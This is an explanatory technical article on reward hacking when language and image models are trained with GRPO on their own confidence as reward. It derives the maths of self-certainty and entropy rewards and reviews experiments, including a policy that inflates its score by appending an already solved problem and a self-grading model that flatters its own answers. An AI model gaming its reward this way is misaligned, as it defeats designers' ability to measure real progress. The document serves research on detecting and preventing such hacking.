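# Reward hacking when a generative model is trained on its own confidence

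## How a model's own confidence becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a generative model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model. For example, a program may compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on generated code, or a second model trained on human ratings may score the output.

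An internal reward is a training reward computed from the model's own probabilities, samples or prediction errors, without correct answers or human ratings. Many papers call this an "intrinsic reward". The reward might be high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word, when many of its answers to the same question agree, or when it accurately removes noise that the trainer added to one of its own images.

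All of these numbers can rise while the model gets no better. A language model can repeat a phrase until each further repetition is almost certain, or give the same answer to every question. An image model can draw blank images. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to represent, or while making that worse. Collapse is the late stage of training in which outputs become degenerate, as in these examples. Hacking can begin well before collapse, while the outputs still look reasonable, so a rising reward is poor evidence of progress on its own.

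### Two kinds of generator

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

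In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. "Confidence" here means how concentrated the model's probability distributions are. A prediction with 98% of its probability on one token is confident whether or not that token is right.

Many recent image generators work by rectified flow, which Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, set out as the basis of their own experiments. Let $x_0$ be an image from the training data and $x_1$ random noise of the same size. A straight line joins the two:

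$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The mixture is all image at $t=0$ and all noise at $t=1$. As $t$ increases, it changes at the constant rate $x_1 - x_0$, called the velocity. During training, the network receives a mixture, its value of $t$ and the text prompt, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, uses the network to predict the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats the prediction and step until $t=0$.

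For a single pixel with an image value of 0.6 and a noise value of −1.0, the mixture at $t=0.25$ is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.20, and the velocity is −1.6. Subtracting $t$ times the velocity from the mixture gives the image value, 0.6, and adding the velocity to the image value gives the noise, −1.0. A prediction of the velocity therefore also gives a prediction of the noise. Kim and Cho reward their model for denoising confidence, which is how accurately it recovers noise added to its own image.

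Most image models also use classifier-free guidance (CFG) when they sample. The sampler computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, then adds $s$ times their difference to the one without: $v_{\text{cfg}} = v_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}})$. At $s=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the image harder towards the prompt.

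In the plain rectified-flow sampler, the starting noise determines every later step, so reinforcement learning has no step probabilities to raise or lower. Kim and Cho build on an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of mixtures at each $t$. Each denoising step then has a probability, as each token does in a language model, so the same algorithm can train both.

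### One training step

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, commonly trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, so that the trainer can tell a good result from an ordinary one. Yang, Fu and colleagues note in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that this second network is often about as large as the policy and needs correspondingly large amounts of memory and computation. GRPO drops this network and estimates the expected reward from a group of rollouts for the same prompt.

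A step begins when the trainer samples $G$ rollouts for one prompt, using a snapshot of the policy written $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The scoring rule gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. The trainer then computes the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a language model, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out. If a rollout contains a sound argument followed by ten lines of repetition, and its total score is above the group's average, the update raises the probability of the repetition along with the argument.

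The update itself changes the current policy $\pi_\theta$ so as to increase the following quantity, here in the form given by *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

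The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the snapshot that produced it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This prevents a single lucky group from changing the model much.

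The last term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the frozen starting model. Yang and colleagues give the usual estimate for a single token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is zero when the policy also gives it 0.2, about 0.19 when the policy gives it 0.4, and about 0.64 when the policy gives it 0.8. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

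Clipping limits how far the model can move in one round of training, but not over many rounds, because the snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves forward with training. The KL penalty grows with the model's total distance from its starting point, because the reference model stays fixed. The penalty is the same for a drift towards better mathematics as for an equally large drift towards repeated text.

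### What the advantage keeps and what it throws away

Two groups of four rollouts illustrate how GRPO handles rewards. The rewards are almost equal in the first group and far apart in the second.

| | Close rewards | Spread-out rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Average | 0.815 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.011 | 0.224 |
| Reward minus average | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
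| Advantage | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The gaps in the second group are twenty times as wide, but the advantages are the same. (The table divides the sum of squares by $G$ to compute the deviation. Some software divides by $G-1$, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both groups.) Adding 0.1 to every reward in a group would not change the advantages, because the average would rise too. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change them either. The rewards therefore affect training only through how they compare within one prompt's group.

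A trainer who fears that a confidence reward is too strong cannot weaken it by scaling it down if it is the only reward, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the scaling. The division does not affect the KL penalty, which the standard form of GRPO places in the training objective rather than in the reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The trainer instead has to raise the penalty's coefficient $\beta$, lower the learning rate or stop earlier.

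If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term affects the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If a group has only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Rewards of 0.800 and 0.801 then produce advantages of −1 and 1, the same as rewards of 0 and 1.

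A small internal term can also dominate when a trainer adds it to another reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, confidence adds at most 0.01, and all four answers to a hard question are wrong. Only the confidence term then varies within the group, and the division scales its small differences up to full size. The table shows the resulting advantages for four wrong answers with confidence of 0.80 to 0.83. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formalises this effect for language-model agents that rarely succeed at their tasks.

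How much harm the amplification does depends on the reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied image models trained on scores from separate reward models, which often give nearly identical scores to similar images. They show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, and they blame the resulting "illusory advantage" for the hacking they observed. Under one reward model the images became oversaturated, and under another they became unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. Pref-GRPO replaces each score with a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that an image wins within its group, and this eased the hacking in their experiments. The gain has to come from a more reliable ordering of the images, because win rates don't make the advantages smaller. Four images in strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which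 again give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Dropping the division is the simpler change. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that the division overestimates advantages, and it examines removal as one way to lower the risk of hacking. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares training with and without the division for text. Removing it improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs when a learned reward model gave dense, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. According to the textbook, a drawback of removal is that questions the model almost always gets wrong carry less weight, even though their few correct answers can be the most instructive in the batch. A confidence score is dense and probably noisy, so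 it is closer to the case where removal helped, although that comparison used a separate reward model.

### Why train without answers, and what has to be true

The first reason to train a model on its own confidence is that checkable answers are expensive. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that training on them requires expert-annotated solutions for mathematics, and test suites and a place to run the code for programming. Their method, Intuitor, uses only self-certainty as the reward, which measures how peaked the model's next-token predictions are.

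A second motive is that reliable correct answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Yang and colleagues add that human checking gets more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks near the limit of expert ability. If this is right, spending more on labels would only postpone the problem.

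Internal rewards can replace reference answers only if a model's confidence goes with correctness. He et al. find a version of this assumption in both of the main families of internal rewards for language models. One family computes the reward from the model's probabilities, assuming that a confident output is more often right. The other computes it from agreement among several rollouts, for instance by majority vote, assuming that independent samples agree on the truth more often than on a mistake. He et al. trace the idea, which predates language models, to the principle that a classifier's boundary between two classes should avoid regions crowded with examples. Earlier researchers applied this principle by training classifiers to make decisive predictions.

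Zhao and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence for the assumption, but only the second is relevant to GRPO. The first is that language models show lower confidence on difficult or unfamiliar problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes this difference between prompts before any update. The assumption therefore has to hold among several answers to the same question, where the more confident ones should be right more often. The second kind of evidence supports this, since earlier work found that self-certainty helped to pick good answers out of a set of candidates for one question. But that work measured a fixed model, and training changes the model that produces the confidence.

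The assumption fails whenever a model is confidently wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper on models that learn from their own generated answers, describes how the model then gives its own mistake too high a reward and training reinforces it. If one rollout answers a question correctly with a confidence score of 0.6 and another answers it incorrectly with a score of 0.9, the wrong answer receives an advantage of 1 and the right one −1. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, and the data contain no answers that could correct the error.

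### Which copy of the model does the scoring

The trainer can compute an internal reward with the current policy, which changes during training (online scoring), or with a frozen earlier copy (offline scoring). The frozen copy may be the starting model that also serves as the reference for the KL penalty, as in Kim and Cho's comparison of online and offline scoring.

Under offline scoring, a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score, so the average reward can rise only if the policy produces different texts. Those texts may be better, or they may be ones that the frozen copy overrates. Because the copy never changes, it will keep overrating them throughout training.

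Online scoring adds a second route to a higher reward, because the score of an unchanged text can rise during training. Suppose a stock sentence scores 0.6 at the start. Each time a rollout containing it beats its group's average, the update makes the sentence more predictable, and it may later score 0.9. A uniform rise would be harmless, since GRPO ignores whatever all rollouts in a group share. But the rise is likely to be largest for the outputs that training has just reinforced, which gives them a further lead in the next group. On the other hand, a scorer that changes with the policy may be harder to exploit, and if training improves the model, its scores may also become more accurate. The definitions alone are not enough to determine whether online scoring is safer than using a fixed scorer.

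### Grades that a model writes for itself

A model can also grade its own answers in writing. The trainer shows it an answer, asks for a mark out of ten, and uses the number in the reply as the reward. As with an internal reward, no human rates the answer. But confidence, agreement and denoising error are measurements that a program computes from the model's probabilities, samples or predictions with a fixed formula, whereas the model generates a written grade as text. Its prompt includes the answer under review, so sentences in the answer can raise the grade. He and colleagues leave such "self-rewarding" methods out of their analysis, and the term "internal reward" does not cover them here either.

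In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on grades it gave its own answers. Training used GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself along with some moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used that number as the answer's reward. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly reward high ratings. Half of the 60 runs used a plain request for a grade. In the other half, the request included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

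All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one regularly announced "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10" in its answers. That last model hacked its reward by flattering its own work, which is not possible when the reward is a formula over probabilities.

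The way advantages are calculated may explain part of the divergence. Even before training, the model gave itself high scores. Under the plain request, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. If 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group receive a 9 and the other receives an 8, the standard formula gives the lower-scoring rollout an advantage of about −3.9, so a single score can determine the direction of an update. Zhong did not test this explanation. He describes the work as mostly a toy project, in which he left most design choices unexamined.

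## Self-certainty as the only reward: the Intuitor experiments

Intuitor (Zhao et al., ICLR 2026) trains models with GRPO, using self-certainty as the only reward. Zhao and colleagues report that it performs nearly as well as training on correct answers in mathematics, and sometimes better on code. They also compared online and offline scoring, and found that the policy learned to hack the reward when the scorer was offline.

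### What self-certainty measures

At each position in an output $o$, a language model gives every entry $j$ of its vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_j$. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every entry the same probability, $1/|V|$. The score of an output is the average over its tokens:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j} \log\big(|V|\,p_j\big).$$

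In a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the likely token contributes log(4 × 0.7) = 1.03 to the sum, and each unlikely token contributes log(4 × 0.1) = −0.92. The total is about −1.72, and multiplying by −1/4 gives a self-certainty of 0.43. The table adds three other cases, along with their entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which falls as predictions become more peaked.

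| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | 0.02 |

Self-certainty has no upper limit, whereas entropy cannot fall below zero. Each time the three unlikely tokens become ten times less likely, self-certainty rises by about 1.7, even when the top token's probability is already almost 1.

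GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so the lack of an upper limit on self-certainty does not make its updates larger. But it does mean that a few nearly certain predictions can outweigh uncertain ones in the average over tokens. Suppose one output has two tokens with self-certainties of 0.43 and 3.80, and another has two tokens at 2.08 each. The first output gets the better reward because its average is higher, at 2.11. By average entropy, however, the first output is less certain, at 0.48 compared with 0.17 for the second. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) list this masking of uncertain passages among the weaknesses of the average in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*.

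Self-certainty gives every vocabulary entry the same weight. With 100,000 entries, the likely token hardly affects the score, which depends almost entirely on how close to zero the probabilities of the other tokens are. The sampled token affects the score only through the predictions that come after it, so an output scores well if it leads into text where each next token is easy to predict.

In earlier work, three of Intuitor's authors found that self-certainty was less biased toward long outputs than measures based on perplexity or entropy, and that it became more useful for picking an answer as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues expected the reward to encourage detailed reasoning, because written-out steps could make the model more confident of its final answer.

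### Results against training on correct answers

The main runs used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The data were the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each update used 128 problems, with seven rollouts sampled for each, so the 58 updates made about one pass through the data. The comparison runs used GRPO with correct answers and the same settings, with no extra tuning for either method.

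The paper gives two values for the KL weight in these runs, 0.005 in the text and 0.0005 in the list of settings. The value of 0.005 is probably right, because a separate test of KL weights includes a run at 0.005 with scores identical to the main result. The paper also gives two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the text and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the list. The smaller one is more plausible, since the paper reports that 3 × 10⁻⁶ was already too high for a 7-billion-parameter model.

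The next table shows accuracy in percent after training on MATH alone. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems like those in the training data. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict what a given Python function will return. The 7B and 14B models needed changes to the training recipe.

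| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | GRPO | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| | Intuitor | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | GRPO | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
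| | GRPO | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Intuitor | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | GRPO | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Intuitor | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In mathematics, Intuitor did a little worse than GRPO with the two smaller models and matched or slightly beat it with the larger ones. On MATH500, it gave the 3B model about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The self-certainty reward must carry some information, because the 3B model got much worse when a random 0 or 1 for each rollout replaced it.

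But part of the gain comes from learning to answer in the expected format. The untrained 1.5B model produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, which probably explains its score of 0.2% on grade-school problems. The untrained 7B model did worse on those problems than the 3B model, which is hard to attribute to weaker arithmetic. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, used its own prompt format instead of the chat format. There, Intuitor raised the 3B model's score only from 37.7% to 37.9%, while GRPO raised it to 40.3%.

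Most of the improvement in mathematics came in the first ten updates. At that point, the 3B model trained with Intuitor scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of GRPO's 75.8% and 59.6%. Zhao and colleagues present this as faster learning, and suggest that a score computed over every token may guide the model better than a single mark for right or wrong. But over the remaining 48 updates, Intuitor's scores slipped to 79.2% and 61.2%, while GRPO's rose well past them.

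The code results are more surprising, since these models had trained only on mathematics. Intuitor raised the 3B model's LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it slightly. In the paper's sample outputs, the Intuitor model usually explained its approach before writing a program, whereas the GRPO model tended to write code at once, and in some samples it returned the unfilled template or refused to help. So the advantage may again come more from how the model responds to a prompt than from skill at programming. With the 7B and 14B models, the two methods scored within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, although Intuitor still led by about four points on CRUXEval-O.

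Training directly on code did no better. After 50 updates on 3,200 problems from the competition site Codeforces, the 3B model again scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. On ten questions tracked through that run, the model first learned to produce valid Python, and only later to reason before writing it.

### How the policy hacked a frozen scorer

To compare the two kinds of scoring, Zhao and colleagues trained one policy on self-certainty scores from the frozen base model and another on scores from the current policy. They used 224 rollouts per update, compared with 896 in the main runs.

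Around the 100th update, the policy with the frozen scorer began to hack the reward by adding an already solved problem after its answer to the question. Its response length rose sharply, and its validation accuracy collapsed at the same time. With the online scorer, training stayed stable and showed no such hacking.

Adding a solved problem can raise the reward because self-certainty is averaged over all tokens, and a long stretch of predictable text pulls the average up. If an answer has 300 tokens with an average score of 20, and the added problem has 600 tokens with an average of 26, the whole output scores 24. The answer to the actual question makes up a third of the scored text, so a wrong answer followed by a solved problem can score higher than a correct answer with nothing added. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell so abruptly. The checking program may have taken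 the result of the added problem as the answer to the original one.

The hack also weakens one reason for choosing self-certainty, the earlier finding that it does not strongly favour long outputs. That finding came from ranking a fixed model's answers, whereas a policy trained to raise the score learned to do so by writing more. The main runs lasted only 58 updates, which may have been too few for this kind of hack to appear, although the different batch sizes make the update counts hard to compare.

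### Whether a moving scorer resists hacking

The authors argue that the online reward prevents the exploitation they saw with a static one because it changes along with the policy. They compare the offline case to a known weakness of separate reward models, which a policy can over-optimise when they stay fixed. With an online scorer, the policy's ordinary answers can also gain self-certainty as training makes them more predictable, so answers with the added problem may no longer score higher.

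However, the added problem's score may rise faster than the scores of ordinary answers. If a few rollouts containing an added problem score highest in their groups, training reinforces them, and an online scorer can then increase their lead, as it can for any text that training has just reinforced.

Zhao and colleagues saw nearly the same behaviour as the offline hack in Intuitor's standard form, which scores online. When they first applied their original recipe to the 7B model, its behaviour collapsed at the very start of training. Even before any update, the model would solve the given problem and then go straight on to an unrelated one, and training reinforced this behaviour.

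The prompts may help explain why the 3B model avoided adding extra problems. Its system prompt included an instruction to stop immediately after giving the final answer in a box, which the 1.5B model's prompt lacked. If both policies in the online-offline comparison had this instruction, it cannot explain the difference between them. But it could still have made extra problems rare at the start, leaving the online scorer with little to reinforce.

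Scoring with the current model is not enough to prevent collapse. A separate experiment used the negative of the model's self-certainty as a loss, so that training maximised the score directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Under a direct loss, the model can raise the score by making its predictions more peaked on the same text. GRPO treats each rollout's score as a fixed number and changes only how likely the rollout is, so it can sharpen predictions only indirectly. At least some of Intuitor's stability therefore comes from GRPO.

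As further evidence against hacking, "Learning to Reason without External Rewards" compares the self-certainty of correct and incorrect answers on MATH500. It uses a Mann–Whitney test, which measures how consistently the values in one group rank above those in another. The policy trained with Intuitor showed the clearest separation. This is encouraging, since a thoroughly hacked score would be high for wrong answers too. But the test pools answers to different problems, and easy problems tend to produce answers that are both confident and correct. The test therefore doesn't isolate how confidence ranks several answers to the same problem, which is what GRPO depends on.

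Lu and colleagues constructed a small example in which a policy that scores itself still favours a wrong answer. The policy writes two tokens. The first is B, C or W, with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C is correct. The prediction for the second token is uniform after B, more peaked after C and most peaked after W, and training never changes these predictions. All outputs share the same prediction for the first token, so subtracting the group's average reward removes its contribution. The advantages therefore depend only on the prediction for the second token, and W receives the highest, followed by C and then B.

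Training first moves probability away from B, and the chance of a correct answer climbs from 19% to about 52%. Probability then concentrates on W, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero while self-certainty rises without limit. A frozen copy of the starting policy would have given the same advantages throughout, because the only part of the score that changes cancels out. Online scoring therefore does not protect here against a mistake the model already makes confidently. The example leaves out the KL penalty, which could halt the decline.

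Real training can follow a similar course. When Lu et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between updates 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In *Two is better than one* (2026), training on online self-certainty alone led to stock answers of about 100 tokens, so the hack can shorten outputs as well as lengthen them. He et al. found that internal rewards eventually collapse whatever the settings, though self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade. The stability that Zhao et al. observed is better read as a delay in hacking than as proof that online scoring prevents it.

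### Settings that the method depends on

Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model with four different KL weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| KL weight | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| 0 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| 0.0001 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.005 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| 0.01 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 | 37.1 |

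The penalty's weight had little effect on mathematics performance but a large effect on code. With no penalty, or with a weight of 0.0001, the model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench than before training. Intuitor's lead over GRPO on that benchmark therefore depended on a suitable weight, and the paper does not report GRPO results at other weights. It describes the penalty as a safeguard against degeneration, since Intuitor has no outside feedback to constrain the policy. In these short runs, though, removing the penalty did not cause a collapse.

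To train the 7B and 14B models, the authors simplified the system prompt to a plain request for a step-by-step solution. They also cut the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and raised the number of rollouts per problem from 7 to 16, though their list of settings says 14. The same list gives a KL weight of 0.01 for these runs. Training then went smoothly. They call this a first, untuned attempt, and because they changed several settings at once, it is unclear how much each one helped.

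At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the 7B model improved briefly and then got worse. Lowering the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ prevented this. For the 3B model, doubling the group size from 7 to 14 rollouts raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.4% on MATH500 and from 79.2% to 81.4% on GSM8K. The authors attribute the gains to less noisy advantages. They did not test the prompt separately, but they expect it to matter a great deal because it is the only guidance the model receives during training besides the reward.

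The starting model also needs some ability to do the task. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B stayed near zero accuracy on MATH after Intuitor training, probably because it could not follow the chat format. The instruction-tuned version improved from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% under GRPO. That gain may not be typical, since *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that internal rewards, including self-certainty, improve base models but tend to make instruction-tuned ones worse. Poor training data, such as incomplete questions, can also do damage because a model may become more confident in writing more problem-like text than in answering. Zhao and colleagues found, however, that the model usually recovered once training returned to cleaner data.

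The 3B model reached its highest reported MATH500 score, 67.2%, after one pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO with correct answers. Two passes of GRPO gave 64.4%. Averaging the advantages from the two methods within a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from GRPO alone.

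## Entropy and likelihood rewards, and the shortcut each one leaves open

Intuitor was one of several methods from 2025 that reward a language model for confidence in its own output. Others use low entropy or high probability instead of self-certainty. The idea comes from work on classifiers. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) trained classifiers on labelled examples while also pushing them towards low-entropy predictions on unlabelled ones. A later method, Tent, adapts a trained classifier to new data by lowering the entropy of its predictions, without using labels. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify Tent as the method most closely related to RENT, their own method for language models.

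A classifier receives its input from outside, so it can lower its entropy only by changing its predictions, for example by putting every image in the same class. A language model writes the text that its later predictions depend on, so it can also lower its entropy by writing text that makes the next words easier to predict. The reward formula determines which text earns the highest reward.

### Entropy, probability and length

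Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position $t$. Three possible rewards for an output $y$ of $|y|$ tokens are the negative entropy per token, the average log-probability per token, and the probability of the whole sequence:

$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H_t, \qquad \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \pi(y \mid x).$$

RENT's reward is the negative entropy per token. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions of a method called EM-RL, neither of which divides by length. EM-RL-token uses $-\sum_t H_t$, and EM-RL-sequence uses $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. *No Free Lunch* compares length-averaged versions of both, so its results do not carry over directly to EM-RL. It also lists a related reward, the "self-confidence" used by RLSC (Li and colleagues, 2025, *Confidence Is All You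 Need*). Like the others, this reward measures how concentrated the model's output distribution is.

A likelihood reward penalises an unlikely word itself, while an entropy reward penalises it only if the text after it is harder to predict. Suppose that after a calculation the model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" a probability of 0.1. The entropy at that position is 0.33 whichever word the sampler draws, but the log-probability is −0.11 for "so" and −2.30 for "wait".

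Length matters even more. The table shows four answers whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9, and the advantages GRPO would give them if they formed one group.

| Tokens | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability per token | Advantage, rewarding probability | Advantage, rewarding log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | −1.05 | −0.105 | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −5.27 | −0.105 | −0.55 | 0.56 |
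| 100 | 0.00003 | −10.54 | −0.105 | −0.59 | −0.14 |
| 200 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −21.07 | −0.105 | −0.59 | −1.55 |

Whole-sequence probability favours only the shortest of the four answers and gives the other three almost the same reward. Log probability spreads the rewards more evenly but still favours short answers. The average log probability per token is the same for all four, so using it as the reward produces no update.

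When a reward is a sum over tokens, as in EM-RL, extra text can never raise it, because entropy is never negative and log-probability is never positive. Zhao and colleagues found that, with a frozen scorer, the policy hacked the reward by adding a solved problem after its answer. The same addition would lower an EM-RL reward. But the sum also penalises useful work. If a model checks its answer in 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.05, the reward falls by 10.

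Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this penalty, but it rewards predictable padding, as it did for self-certainty. It can even give the less likely output a higher reward. For example, a model might have only two possible outputs, one of 2 tokens with a probability of 0.7 and one of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3. Their average log-probabilities are −0.18 and −0.06, so training shifts probability to the longer one. The entropy of the choice between them rises until both are equally likely, then falls as the longer output becomes more likely.

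### Sharpening towards what the model already preferred

Sharpening means moving probability towards outputs the model already preferred. With a frozen scorer, it is possible to calculate exactly how far a likelihood reward would take it. Suppose the trainer scores each output by its log-probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and uses the same model as the reference for the KL penalty. For one prompt, the policy then maximises

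$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Because $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+1/\beta}$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

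$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 3. If three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by the total gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. These new probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct, so accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 78% if the first answer is correct but falls from 30% to 17% if the second is. Sharpening therefore helps on average only if the model's most probable answer is correct often enough.

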